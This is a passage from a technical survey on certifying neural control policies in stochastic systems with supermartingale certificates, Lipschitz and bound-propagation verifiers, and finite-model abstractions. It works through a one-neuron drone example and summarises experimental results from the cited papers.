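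So the comparison shows that a flexible template beats a linear one when the risk is far from linear. The network was compared only with linear templates, so it may not beat every classical template. None of the programs contains a trained policy, which would be much harder for Z3 to handle.

### From programs to controllers

The first experiments with trained policies replaced the exact solver with a check on a grid of states. In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) wanted to prove stability, meaning that the closed loop converges with probability 1 to a region that it never leaves. They assumed that the system cannot leave the region, so they only had to prove that it gets there, and an RSM is enough for that.

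The policies had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons each, and the RSM network had one layer of 128. The two tasks, each with a state of two numbers, were a simple linear system with a limit on the control action and an inverted pendulum with noise in its angle and speed. When the check failed at a grid state, the learner sampled more next states from that state to improve the estimate of the expected value. The loop found a certificate in four rounds and 559 seconds for the linear system, and in two rounds and 176 seconds for the pendulum.

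In 2022, Žikelić and colleagues extended this to reach-avoid properties. They used two hidden layers of 128 neurons for both the policy and the RASM, and allowed three hours per run. As a baseline, they trained an RSM without any safety condition and then read off a bound from its smallest value on the unsafe set. These are the highest success probabilities that each method proved:

| Task | RSM, safety bound afterwards | RASM |
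|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | none | 90.4% |

An RSM can prove arrival even if its values near the unsafe set are barely higher than at the start, but the safety bound is then weak. Adding the safety condition to the loss pushes training toward a V that rises steeply near the unsafe set.

These early results showed that the method could handle policies with hundreds of neurons, which Farkas' lemma could not realistically do. The systems were still very small, and a proved failure bound of 7 to 10% would be unacceptable for most safety-critical uses. (Later work improved both the check and the form of the certificate.)

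### Which policy does the proof cover?

The 93.3% in the table is for a policy that was modified after ordinary reinforcement learning. Žikelić and colleagues first trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. The learner then changed the policy and the RASM together until the proof succeeded. The policy determines the next states, so the decrease penalty depends on the policy's weights as well as on V. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the penalty by changing either V or the policy.

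In the one-neuron example, V(x) = exp(0.6(x − 10)) is not a certificate on the real line, because just above x = 1 the policy's action is only about ½ and V rises by 34% on average. Joint training could remove this violation by making the policy take action 1 everywhere. V would then be a valid RASM, and the proved success probability on the real line would rise from 0.918 to 0.9975. As in the distillation example, the change would not affect runs from x = 10. But a run from x = 10.5 can reach 1.5, where the two policies act differently, and the new proof does not cover the old policy there.

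In a second experiment, Žikelić and colleagues compared the two approaches on policies that had only 20 rounds of PPO training instead of 100:

| Task | Policy fixed | Policy retrained with the RASM |
|---|---|---|
| 2D system | no proof after 10 rounds | 96.7% after 4 rounds |
| Collision avoidance | no proof after 9 rounds | 80.9% after 3 rounds |
| Inverted pendulum | no proof after 7 rounds | no proof after 7 rounds |

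The method proved nothing on any task when the policy was fixed. Žikelić and colleagues describe the starting policies as unsafe, so finding no proof may have been the correct result, and we can't tell from the experiment how often the search would miss a certificate for a good policy. The experiment does show that retraining can repair a policy, though not always. Oddly, the 2D system did better here than after longer initial training, which suggests that differences of a few percentage points between such results mean little.

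Retraining makes sense for a developer who is free to change the controller. It's less useful for an outside certifier, who has to judge the weights a company intends to deploy. The certifier should check that the proof applies to exactly those weights. The developer should measure how well the retrained policy still does its job, since the loss doesn't reward speed, comfort or fuel economy.

Lechner and colleagues kept the policy fixed while searching for a certificate, but they had trained that policy with a penalty on its Lipschitz constant, which made the later check easier. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the method works on policies trained for reward alone.

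### Splitting a long task into certified steps

Longer tasks can be certified in pieces. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) presents CLAPS, a method for specifications that combine reach-avoid tasks in sequence or as alternatives, such as "go to A or B, then to C, and avoid the obstacles". CLAPS turns the specification into a graph without cycles, whose nodes are regions of the state space and whose edges are reach-avoid tasks. It trains a separate policy together with a RASM for each edge it needs. The overall policy follows a path through the graph and switches to the next edge's policy on reaching each region.

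If the RASM for each edge covers every state in the region where that edge starts, the success probabilities multiply along the path. Five edges at 90% each guarantee only 59% overall, and guaranteeing 90% overall over the same five edges requires about 97.9% per edge.

CLAPS therefore needs better bounds for each edge, and the same paper shows that a RASM gives a stronger guarantee than the original theorem stated. Let L = 1/(1 − ρ). Where V is at most L, an expected decrease of ε is at least a fraction ε/L of V, so V shrinks on average by some factor q < 1 at each step. V/qᵗ, where t is the number of steps taken, is therefore still a supermartingale. If V takes at least n steps to rise from its starting value to L, the failure probability is at most qⁿ/L, instead of the old bound of 1/L.

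For the one-neuron policy, the certificate V(x) = exp(0.25(x − 10)) gave a failure bound of 0.082. On the integers, q is 0.878, and a run needs at least ten steps to get from 10 to 20. The same certificate therefore gives a new bound of 0.082 × 0.878¹⁰, or about 0.022.

Žikelić and colleagues tested a prototype of CLAPS on Stochastic Nine Rooms, an existing navigation environment to which they added random disturbances. CLAPS learned policies with formal guarantees for complex tasks there, and the experiments showed that splitting up the tasks was necessary. CLAPS trains new policies for the proof and does not certify an existing controller. Splitting a task also leaves the number of state variables unchanged, so checking a certificate for each edge is still difficult in many dimensions.

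### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a second network to estimate the policy's value function, the expected sum of future rewards. An earlier section treated this estimate as at best a candidate certificate, because it satisfies the Bellman equation only roughly. In their 2026 paper on value functions, Abate and colleagues prove that with a suitable reward, the exact value function does yield a certificate, even for requirements that never end.

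Their theorems concern a Streett pair (A, B), which requires a run that visits A infinitely often to visit B infinitely often too. Let U consist of B and all states from which the run will never visit A or B again. The reward is 1 at each step in U and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor γ < 1 that makes later rewards count less. The theorem assumes that

- a supporting invariant contains the starting states;
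- from every state in the invariant, the run reaches U with probability 1;
- the expected time to reach U is at most some constant H from every state of the invariant that is in A but not in B.

If v is the policy's value function for this reward, then W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − v(s) is a Streett supermartingale.

The reason is easiest to see when U is a target that the run never leaves. If the run arrives after T steps, it collects γᵀ/(1 − γ) in total, and therefore

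W(s) = E[1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹].

This is the expected time to the target with later steps discounted, so it is close to the undiscounted expected time when γ is close to 1. At each step it falls on average by E[γᵀ⁻¹], which is at least γ^(H − 1). For the one-neuron policy with γ = 0.99, again ignoring the unsafe set, W falls on average by at least 0.91 in one step from x = 10.

U can be hard to compute because it depends on what the policy will do forever. A second theorem avoids U by using a reward that is positive in B and negative in A outside B, and by applying the discount only at those states. The theorem assumes that, from any state in the invariant, a run passes through A at most H times on average before it first reaches B. The positive reward must also be large enough relative to the penalty. For γ = 0.99, the required ratio is about 8.4 when H = 7 and about 15,000 when H = 500.

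Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a 20×20 grid with walls, where each move goes sideways with probability 1/3. For each of eight temporal-logic requirements, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability 1 and one that doesn't. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations and checked the conditions at every state. The certificates were valid for every satisfying policy and failed for every other policy, in agreement with the model checker PRISM.

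This approach certifies the given policy, because computing the value function does not change the policy's weights. But the theorems apply only to policies that satisfy the requirement with probability 1, so they do not cover, for example, the drone's reach-avoid property, which holds with probability 0.99775.

The theorems hold for continuous states, but Abate and colleagues left experiments on such states for later. A network would have to approximate the value function there, and the approximation may have to be very accurate. If the estimate of W is off by at most δ everywhere, its expected fall can be up to 2δ smaller than that of the exact W. With γ = 0.99 and a target 100 steps away on average, the guaranteed fall is about 0.37, so the error must stay below 0.18 on a function that can range from 0 to 100. With a target 500 steps away, the error must stay below about 0.003. Under the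 second reward design, the exact W stays constant on average at states outside A and B, where the rule forbids any rise, so even a tiny error in the wrong direction breaks the certificate.

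## Checking a neural certificate on every state

Training tests a certificate at finitely many states, and a certificate that fails at any other state proves nothing. The verifier therefore has to cover the whole state space, which is usually the bottleneck. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) identify network size and the number of state variables as the two limits on this check. Recent methods have made much more progress on network size than on the number of state variables.

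### From one state to a whole cell

The conditions at the starting states and the unsafe states involve only V, so they are fairly easy to check. The expected decrease is harder because it combines V with the policy, the dynamics and the noise. For reach-avoid supermartingales (RASMs), Žikelić and colleagues check it in four steps:

1. divide the state space into small boxes, or cells;
2. at the centre of each cell, compute an upper bound on the expected next value of V;
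3. add an allowance for the other states in the cell;
4. accept the cell if the total is below the smallest value of V in the cell.

The allowance comes from Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Write L_V, L_f and L_π for the constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. If the state moves by a distance τ, the action changes by at most L_π·τ, so the next state changes by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ. V at the next state then changes by at most Kτ, where

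K = L_V · L_f · (1 + L_π).

For the one-neuron policy and the ranking certificate V(x) = x + 1.5, L_V and L_f are 1 and L_π is ½, so K = 1.5. In a cell with centre c and half-width r, the expected next value from the centre is V(c) − π(c), and the smallest value of V is V(c) − r. The cell therefore passes if π(c) > Kr + r = 2.5r. The hardest cell to pass is the one next to x = 1, where the action is weakest. Dividing the interval from 1 to 20 into 40 equal cells is enough for every cell to pass, so 40 evaluations of the policy verify the certificate at every state in that interval.

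The allowance is larger than necessary. When x rises, this policy also pushes harder, so x − π(x) never changes by more than x does. The formula for K doesn't account for this because it adds the two effects together.

With continuous noise, the verifier also has to divide the noise range into cells. It multiplies the probability of each noise cell by the largest next value of V over that cell, and adds up the results. If the noise in the example were uniform between −2 and 2, a verifier with four noise cells would use the upper ends −1, 0, 1 and 2, whose average is ½ instead of the true mean of 0. This error cancels the whole effect of the policy near x = 1, so the proof fails there. With 40 noise cells, the error is only 0.05.

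Noise cells multiply the computation needed for every state cell. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses 144 noise cells for most tasks with two noise components and 216 for a task with three. It also assumes that the noise is bounded, which rules out a normal distribution unless its tails are cut off.

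The number of state cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 200 cells per variable, a system with two variables has 40,000 cells, one with four has 1.6 billion, and one with ten has about 10²³. A computer that checks a million cells per second would take 27 minutes to check the four-variable system and about three billion years to check the ten-variable one.

### High probabilities and steep certificates

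A RASM V is at most 1 at the starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe states. If these sets are one unit apart, V must increase by at least 1/(1 − ρ) − 1 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least that large. This lower bound is 9 for ρ = 0.9 and 999,999 for ρ = 0.999999, and the cells have to shrink accordingly.

Badings and colleagues avoid this by training the network to represent the logarithm of a RASM. Such a function U, a logarithmic RASM, has to meet three conditions:

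- U(s) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- U(s) ≥ log(1/(1 − ρ)) at every unsafe state;
- for some fixed ε > 0, log E[exp(U(s')) | s] ≤ U(s) − ε at every state outside the target where U(s) < log(1/(1 − ρ)).

The function exp(U) is then an ordinary RASM, so the old soundness proof still applies. For ρ = 0.999999 and sets one unit apart, U only has to increase by log(1,000,000), about 13.8.

The third condition still averages exp(U), which is just as steep, so the gain depends on how the verifier extends the result from the centre of a cell to the rest of it. Within a cell, U at the next state changes by at most Kτ, where K now uses the Lipschitz constant of U, so exp(U) changes by at most a factor of exp(Kτ). The verifier can take this factor out of the average and subtract Kτ from U. The allowance is then large only where the RASM is large. A single Lipschitz constant for the RASM would give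 every cell the allowance needed where the RASM is steepest.

In the one-neuron example, taking the logarithm of the RASM exp(0.25(x − 10)) gives the straight line U(x) = 0.25(x − 10). With equal cells between 1 and 20, and the ordinary RASM capped at its unsafe level of 12.2, the ordinary decrease check needs about 85,000 cells and the logarithmic check needs about 1,000. Most of those 1,000 cells are still smaller than necessary, because the expected decrease is tiny only near x = 1. If each cell is as wide as the check allows at its location, 53 are enough.

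Badings and colleagues calculate that when ρ = 0.9999, the logarithmic check allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension. With four state variables, this would reduce the number of cells by a factor of about 13 million.

### Tighter Lipschitz constants

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is intractable in general. The usual upper bound multiplies the constants of the layers, as if the worst cases of all layers could occur together. Consider a small network from Badings and colleagues' paper, with inputs x and y:

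```
h1  := ReLU(4x - y)
h2  := ReLU(y - x)
out := h1 + 2*h2
```

If we measure a change in a vector by the sum of the absolute changes in its entries, the first layer has a Lipschitz constant of 5 and the second a constant of 2. The usual bound for the whole network is their product, 10, but the true constant is 4.

Two improvements close this gap. The first weights each neuron by its influence on the output. Here h1 counts half as much as h2, which lowers the bound to 6. The second uses the identity ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|. The ½z term is linear, so for this term the verifier can multiply the weight matrices before measuring the product, which lets opposite effects cancel. With both improvements the bound is 4, which is exact.

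For the trained networks, this calculation took 0.2 seconds the first time and 0.0002 seconds after that. LipBaB, a tool that searches for the exact Lipschitz constant, usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound. But the fast bounds are loose: for the certificates on one task, they averaged 545, while ten minutes of LipBaB placed the constant between 92 and 421.

### Results for stochastic systems in discrete time

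Badings and colleagues tested these ideas on policies and certificates with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. They ran each experiment ten times with a 30-minute limit, and counted the experiment as a failure if three or more runs timed out. The table shows the highest success probability that each version of the verifier proved, from a fixed list ranging from 0.8 to 0.999999, and the average time.

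| Task (state variables) | Neither improvement | Lipschitz bounds only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system (2) | 0.999 (699 s) | 0.9999 (545 s) | 0.999999 (51 s) | 0.999999 (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout (2) | none | none | 0.99 (668 s) | 0.999999 (175 s) |
| Pendulum (2) | 0.8 (721 s) | 0.9 (191 s) | 0.999999 (218 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance (2) | 0.8 (252 s) | 0.99 (391 s) | 0.999999 (227 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
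| Triple integrator (3) | none from 0.9 up | 0.9 (1,208 s) | 0.999999 (1,197 s) | 0.999999 (454 s) |
| Planar robot (3) | none | none | none | 0.9999 (400 s) |

The logarithm helps more than the better Lipschitz bounds, but the two hardest tasks needed both. Žikelić and colleagues' failure bounds for the pendulum and collision-avoidance tasks thus fell from 8–10% to one in a million, which safety engineers might accept. This improvement does not extend to every task with three variables, since the planar robot could not be certified at a probability of 0.999999.

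Badings and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments on a drone with four state variables (two positions and two speeds). They proved a success probability of 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs, and with networks of two hidden layers instead of three. This would have been impossible with 200 cells per variable. The first grid has about 34 cells per variable by their definition of a cell, or 1.3 million in total, and the verifier splits only the cells that fail.

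When a cell fails, the verifier tests the actual condition at the cell's centre before splitting it. If the centre also fails the condition, no finer grid can help, and the verifier sends that state to the learner as a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the cell, more finely if the cell failed by a wide margin. A typical task took three to ten rounds of verification, each lasting about 20 seconds.

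The learner again adjusted the policy along with the certificate, so these proofs cover only the adjusted policies. The starting policies in the table had also been trained with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants. In a separate test on the two-variable tasks, Badings and colleagues dropped this penalty and used four other reinforcement learning algorithms. The method still reached 0.999999 in most cases, usually within a few minutes, but no single choice of training settings worked for every task.

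### Looking inside the network

A Lipschitz constant summarises a whole network in one number, whereas bound propagation passes each cell through the network layer by layer to compute bounds specific to that cell.

The simplest version uses intervals. For example, the true action of the one-neuron policy π(x) = x/2 − ReLU(x/2 − 1) lies between 0.5 and 1 on the cell 1 ≤ x ≤ 3. Interval propagation gives bounds of 0.5 to 1.5 for x/2 and 0 to 0.5 for the neuron's output, so its bounds for the action are 0 to 1.5. An action of 0 would mean no progress, so the decrease check fails. The bounds are loose because both terms depend on the same x, but interval propagation bounds them separately.

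Linear bound propagation keeps x in the formulas. On this cell, the neuron's output is never above the line x/4 − 1/4. The action is therefore at least x/4 + 1/4, which is at least 0.5, so the decrease check succeeds. To bound the action from above, we need a line that is never above the neuron's output. Any line α(x/2 − 1) with α between 0 and 1 works. With α = 0 the action is at most 1.5, and with α = 1 it is at most 1, which is exact. The method α-CROWN chooses these slopes by gradient descent. The result stays sound because every allowed slope gives a valid bound.

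If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately, which is called branch-and-bound. It can split the cell, or it can split a neuron into the cases "on" and "off". In the example, splitting the cell at x = 2 does the same thing as splitting the neuron, because the neuron switches there. In a deep network, the states where a neuron switches form a complicated surface, and ordinary bound propagation cannot use the fact that a neuron is on. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that β-CROWN adds this information to the bounds through extra multipliers. A graphics card can process many of the resulting parts at once.

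The main alternative is an SMT solver such as Z3, which works with the exact conditions and so never rejects a good certificate because of loose bounds. However, its running time grows quickly with the number of neurons. The solver dReal also handles functions such as tanh and sine, up to a small numerical tolerance. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training with Hard Constraints* that this tolerance can produce false counterexamples, which lead to extra rounds of training.

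Branch-and-bound can also take exponential time if it has to split every neuron, but often it doesn't have to. The template methods needed a separate copy of the decrease condition for every activation region, whereas a bound on a cell holds for all the activation regions inside it. The verifier therefore only has to split cells until the bounds prove the inequality.

### Faster checks for systems without randomness

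Vertovec and colleagues give the clearest speed comparison, for checking control barrier functions on deterministic systems in continuous time. A control barrier function defines a region where, from every state, some allowed action keeps the system inside. This doesn't guarantee that a trained policy will choose such an action, but a guard around the policy could use the function to override dangerous choices.

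The condition involves the slope of the certificate as well as its value. Vertovec and colleagues therefore extended linear bound propagation to the derivatives of a network. They divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions, and split any inconclusive one along its longest edge. On identical tanh networks, they compared their method with dReal:

| Hidden layers | Linear bounds | Regions | dReal |
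|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |

On the benchmarks where dReal finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. Most of the benchmarks have two state variables. The slowest, which appears to be a cart-pole with four, took 36 minutes and about three million regions, although its network has only two layers of 64 neurons. The network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons needed about 9,000 regions. The extra state variables therefore seem to have added far more work than the extra neurons.

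Akinwande and colleagues apply branch-and-bound to an entire closed loop with a neural policy. They write out a fixed number of time steps as one computation, with a copy of the policy and the dynamics for each step, and propagate linear bounds through it. This preserves the relationships between states at different times, which would be lost if each step had a separate interval. Because the dynamics can be nonlinear, the method also needs upper and lower linear bounds on them. When the result is inconclusive, the algorithm splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable, and splitting the range tightens the bounds on the dynamics. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

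These proofs allow disturbances of limited size but assign them no probabilities. Like any worst-case analysis, such a tool would therefore reject the one-neuron policy over ten steps or more. The proofs also cover only the chosen number of steps, while a supermartingale covers runs of any length.

Bound propagation itself can help with random systems because it can bound V over each noise cell before the verifier takes the average. Vertovec and colleagues note that researchers have already used linear bounds for stochastic barrier functions in discrete time. But the speed-ups in the table may not fully carry over, since each state cell then involves many noise cells.

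### Certificates in continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, and a model with discrete steps may behave differently. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) compares two versions of a system that drifts towards 0 at half its current value per unit of time. After one unit of time, the average state falls to about 61% of its starting value in the continuous version and to 50% in the version with steps of length 1. A certificate for the discrete model therefore does not certify the continuous one.

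The usual continuous model is a stochastic differential equation, which combines a drift f with random motion of strength g. In one dimension, the expected rate of change of V is

f(x)·V'(x) + ½·g(x)²·V''(x),

and this must be negative wherever the discrete rule would require an expected decrease. Suppose the drone in the one-neuron example has drift −π(x) and noise of strength 2. For V(x) = exp(c(x − 10)), the rate is (2c² − c·π(x))·V(x), which is negative if π(x) > 2c. The action is at least ½ outside the target, so any positive c below 0.25 works. The limit in discrete time was nearly the same, at about 0.26.

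The verifier no longer needs noise cells because the second-derivative term accounts for the noise. But it has to bound the first and second derivatives of a network, and V cannot use ReLU neurons because ReLU has no second derivative at its kink. Neustroev and colleagues found that interval bounds on the rate of change were much looser than bounds on V itself. Many cells failed at first, and their verifier halves each failed cell along every dimension, producing four smaller cells with two state variables and 32 with five.

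Their method was the first to produce proven neural certificates for random systems in continuous time. They tried it on two systems with two state variables: a pendulum with a neural policy, and geometric Brownian motion, a process common in finance, with a simple linear policy. The search needed about 3 checks for the pendulum, averaging 15 seconds each, and about 11 for geometric Brownian motion, averaging 21 seconds each.

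Kong and colleagues combine training and checking. Their loss uses the guaranteed bounds on each cell instead of sampled values, so a loss of zero is a proof. During training, they repeatedly split the cells with the worst violations and merge neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin. The table compares the two methods for a success probability of 0.95.

| System | State variables | Neustroev and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
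|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 129 s, 49,306 cells | 423 s, 9,227 cells |
| Brownian motion | 2 | 54 s, 92,911 cells | 14 s, 607 cells |
| Brownian motion | 3 | out of memory at 434,186 cells | 640 s, 7,319 cells |
| Brownian motion | 4 | not run | 4,241 s, 61,228 cells |
| Brownian motion | 5 | not run | 114,282 s, 342,208 cells |

The run with five variables took almost 32 hours, 27 times as long as the run with four. If a sixth variable multiplied the time by the same factor, the run would take about five weeks. Brownian motion is also an easy test because its drift is linear. When Kong and colleagues trained a neural policy together with the certificate for a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, the run took almost 23 hours. They proved a success probability of 0.95, and none of their simulated runs failed.

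For ten state variables, a million random states replaced the cells. A linear program then chose the weights of a trained certificate's last layer, with the other layers fixed, so that the conditions held at every sampled state. This took 94 seconds and gave a nominal success probability of 0.999994. The formal guarantee is weaker than a proof. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions hold everywhere except on a set with a probability of at most 0.00013 under the sampling distribution.

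If the samples are uniform, violations with this share of a ten-dimensional box could fill a cube 41% as wide as the box in every direction, and a run might pass through that cube with high probability. Kong and colleagues state that the bound on the success probability holds only if the conditions also hold in the exceptional set. The method is useful for finding a good candidate, but a certifier should not treat 0.999994 as a proved figure.

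### Dimension and structure

The complete proofs in these experiments cover systems with at most five state variables. Complete proofs may still be possible for some systems with ten variables, because the count of 10²³ cells assumes a uniform grid and a system whose variables all interact.

Suppose ten drones each have the one-neuron policy, and none affects the others. The combined system has ten state variables, so a joint grid with 53 cells per drone would have 1.7 × 10¹⁷ cells. A certifier can instead check a separate certificate for each drone, with 530 cells in total. The probability that at least one drone fails is at most the sum of the ten bounds, even if the same gusts of wind hit all of them. Each bound therefore has to be at most a tenth of the failure probability allowed for the whole system, which is easy to achieve with logarithmic certificates.

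Few real systems separate completely into independent parts, but many nearly do. In the drone model with four state variables that Badings and colleagues used, motion in one direction depends on the other direction only through the policy. The equations for the other direction contain one small term that depends on the first. The verifier could treat this term as a bounded disturbance and lose little precision. However, the obstacles involve both positions, so the safety condition still links the two directions.

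The policy is often the larger obstacle to splitting up a system. A standard network uses every state variable to choose every action, so it can connect parts of the system that the physics keeps separate. A developer who wants a certificate could give each part its own small network and limit what passes between them. The developer has to do this before training, and it may reduce performance. An outside certifier who receives one large network has to prove that the unwanted connections are weak, which again requires bounding the network over the full state space.

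## Replacing the continuous system with a finite model

A certifier can avoid searching for a certificate by dividing the state space into cells, treating each cell as one state of a finite model, and using software to compute the probability of failure. The methods described so far used cells only to check a certificate that had already been found.

The software is a probabilistic model checker, which takes a finite Markov model and a property and solves the Bellman equations for the probability that the property holds. PRISM and Storm are two widely used model checkers. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates Storm on a children's board game with about 22,500 states. Players who choose optimally win the game with probability 0.6314.

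If the environment is finite, like a grid world, the certifier can use a model checker directly. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) does this by building the Markov chain that a trained policy induces on a finite MDP. A continuous environment first needs an abstraction, a finite model that allows everything the real system can do.

### From regions to intervals of probability

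Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, describe a standard construction for systems with known dynamics:

1. Divide the state space into finitely many parts, each entirely inside or entirely outside the target and the unsafe set.
2. Divide the noise range into cells with known probabilities.
3. For each part and noise cell, compute a region that contains every possible next state.
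4. For each pair of parts s and r, add up the probabilities of the noise cells whose region lies entirely inside r. This is a lower bound on the probability of moving from s to r. Adding up all the noise cells whose region touches r gives an upper bound.

With a neural policy, the third step requires bounds on the network's actions over each part, which bound propagation can supply. The result is an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), a finite model whose transition probabilities are intervals instead of single numbers. If the policy is fixed and no choice of action remains, the model reduces to an interval Markov chain, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out.

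The model checker solves the model by assuming an adversary who can pick, at every step, any distribution that fits the intervals. It computes the highest and lowest failure probabilities that such an adversary can achieve. In the real system, the chances of moving to each part depend on exactly where the state is within the current part, but they always fit the intervals. The adversary could therefore choose the same distributions as the real system, so the true failure probability must lie between the two results.

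Small uncertainties can add up over a run. When Volk and colleagues replace the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with the interval from 5/36 to 7/36, the best winning probability can be anything from 0.4315 to 0.7961.

### A model with four parts

For the one-neuron policy, let the parts be the target T (x ≤ 1), a low part L (1 < x < 10.5), a high part H (10.5 ≤ x < 20) and the unsafe set U (x ≥ 20). From H, noise of +2 raises the state by 1, to between 11.5 and 21, which could be in H or U. Noise of −2 lowers it by 3, to between 7.5 and 17, which could be in L or H. Neither region fits inside a single part, so every lower bound from H is 0. The lower bounds from L are also 0, for the same reason.

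| From | To T | To L | To H | To U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0 to ½ | 0 to 1 | 0 to ½ | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 to ½ | 0 to 1 | 0 to ½ |

An adversary that maximizes the failure probability can move the run from L to H with probability ½ and otherwise keep it in L, then move it from H to U in the same way, so the run eventually fails with probability 1. An adversary that minimizes the failure probability can bring every run down to T. The guaranteed interval for the failure probability is therefore 0 to 1, which is useless. A ten-step deadline barely helps, because the upper bound from x = 10 is still 0.989, while the true probability is 1/1024.

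Cutting the range from 1 to 20 at every whole number gives 19 parts, plus T and U. From the part 10 ≤ x < 11, the state moves into 11 ≤ x < 12 or 7 ≤ x < 8, each with probability exactly ½. The only part with any uncertainty is 4 ≤ x < 5, because a fall of 3 from there can land either exactly on 1, which is in the target, or above it. In this model, the failure probability from x = 10 is between 0.002250 and 0.002254. The best certificate so far on the real line proved only an upper bound of 0.0041.

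### When a finer partition does not help

These 19 parts work so well because the steps of this walk are whole numbers. With 20, 100 or 1,000 equal parts, the guaranteed interval is 0 to 1 again. From a part in the middle of the range, a rise of 1 now leads to a region that overlaps two parts. Under the intervals, each of these two parts can have a probability of up to ½, and the parts below can have a probability of 0. The adversary can therefore put all the probability on the two upper parts and climb at every step, as if the noise were always +2.

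Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, prove that interval MDPs built from such regions can keep the trivial bounds 0 and 1 however fine the partition becomes. (If the noise is simple enough to compute tight transition probabilities directly, for instance additive and Gaussian, interval MDPs can converge.)

A set-valued MDP avoids the problem. For each noise cell, it records the group of parts the next state might be in and gives the whole group the noise cell's exact probability. The adversary can choose only within a group. With 100 parts in the one-neuron example, the run must then go down with probability ½ at each step, and the upper bound on the failure probability falls from 1 to about 0.006. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that for systems with a bounded probability density, the bounds converge to the true probability over any finite number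 of steps. On a temperature-control task with one variable, eight rounds of refinement narrowed the gap between the set-valued bounds to within 2%, using 1,280 parts. Refinement did not improve the interval MDP's bounds.

### Randomised neural policies

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a randomised policy, a network that outputs a probability for each action. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses interval MDPs to verify such policies. The paper's environments have no noise, so all the randomness comes from the policy, and the intervals describe how much its action probabilities vary within a region.

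The method begins with the region of possible initial states and builds the model one time step at a time. It bounds the network's outputs for each region using mixed-integer linear programming, which represents each ReLU neuron with an on-off variable. If the probability of some action varies by more than a threshold φ across a region, the method splits that region. It then computes where each action can lead. An extension of PRISM solves the finished model.

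The policies had two hidden layers of 32 neurons for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other tasks. Bacci and Parker tried three kinds of region: rectangles, octagons (which also have diagonal sides), and more general polyhedra. The table leaves out the general polyhedra, which they used only for cruise control, where they gave looser bounds than octagons. "Merged" means that the method replaced a new region with an earlier one that contained it, which usually saves time but can loosen the bound.

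| Task | Steps | Regions | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small starting region | 20 | rectangles, φ = 0.1, merged | 0 | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles, φ = 0.1, merged | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 | octagons, φ = 0.1, merged | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles, φ = 0.5, merged | 0.62 | 29 min |
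| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, φ = 0.33 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles, φ = 0.5 | 0.057 | 69 min |

For cruise control, the most precise setting took about five times as long as the coarsest and lowered the bound by a factor of 20. The first bound for the ball, 0.63, was entirely due to the abstraction's imprecision, since an analysis using octagons proved that the same policy cannot fail within 20 steps. The horizons are short because they were typically the longest the method could handle within three hours, and the cruise control bound covers only seven steps.

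However, the method certifies the policy it is given, whereas most of the neural supermartingale results came from policies that the learner had changed. Bacci and Parker trained their networks with a standard algorithm and mostly default settings, and didn't adjust them to make the proof easier.

### Newer models and tools

More recent work has focused on making the finite models tighter and smaller. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) checked a fixed temperature controller for buildings with two to four rooms, using one state variable per room. The gap is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success.

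| Rooms | Parts | Gap, interval MDP | Gap, set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 1,729 | 0.066 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 |

With four rooms, the set-valued model took 7.4 minutes to build and solve, compared with 1.9 minutes for the interval MDP. A vehicle with three state variables and nonlinear friction was much harder. With 27,001 parts, the gap was 0.50 for the interval MDP and 0.26 for the set-valued model. The method computed the vehicle's controller from the finite model, so even these results did not require bounding a trained network.

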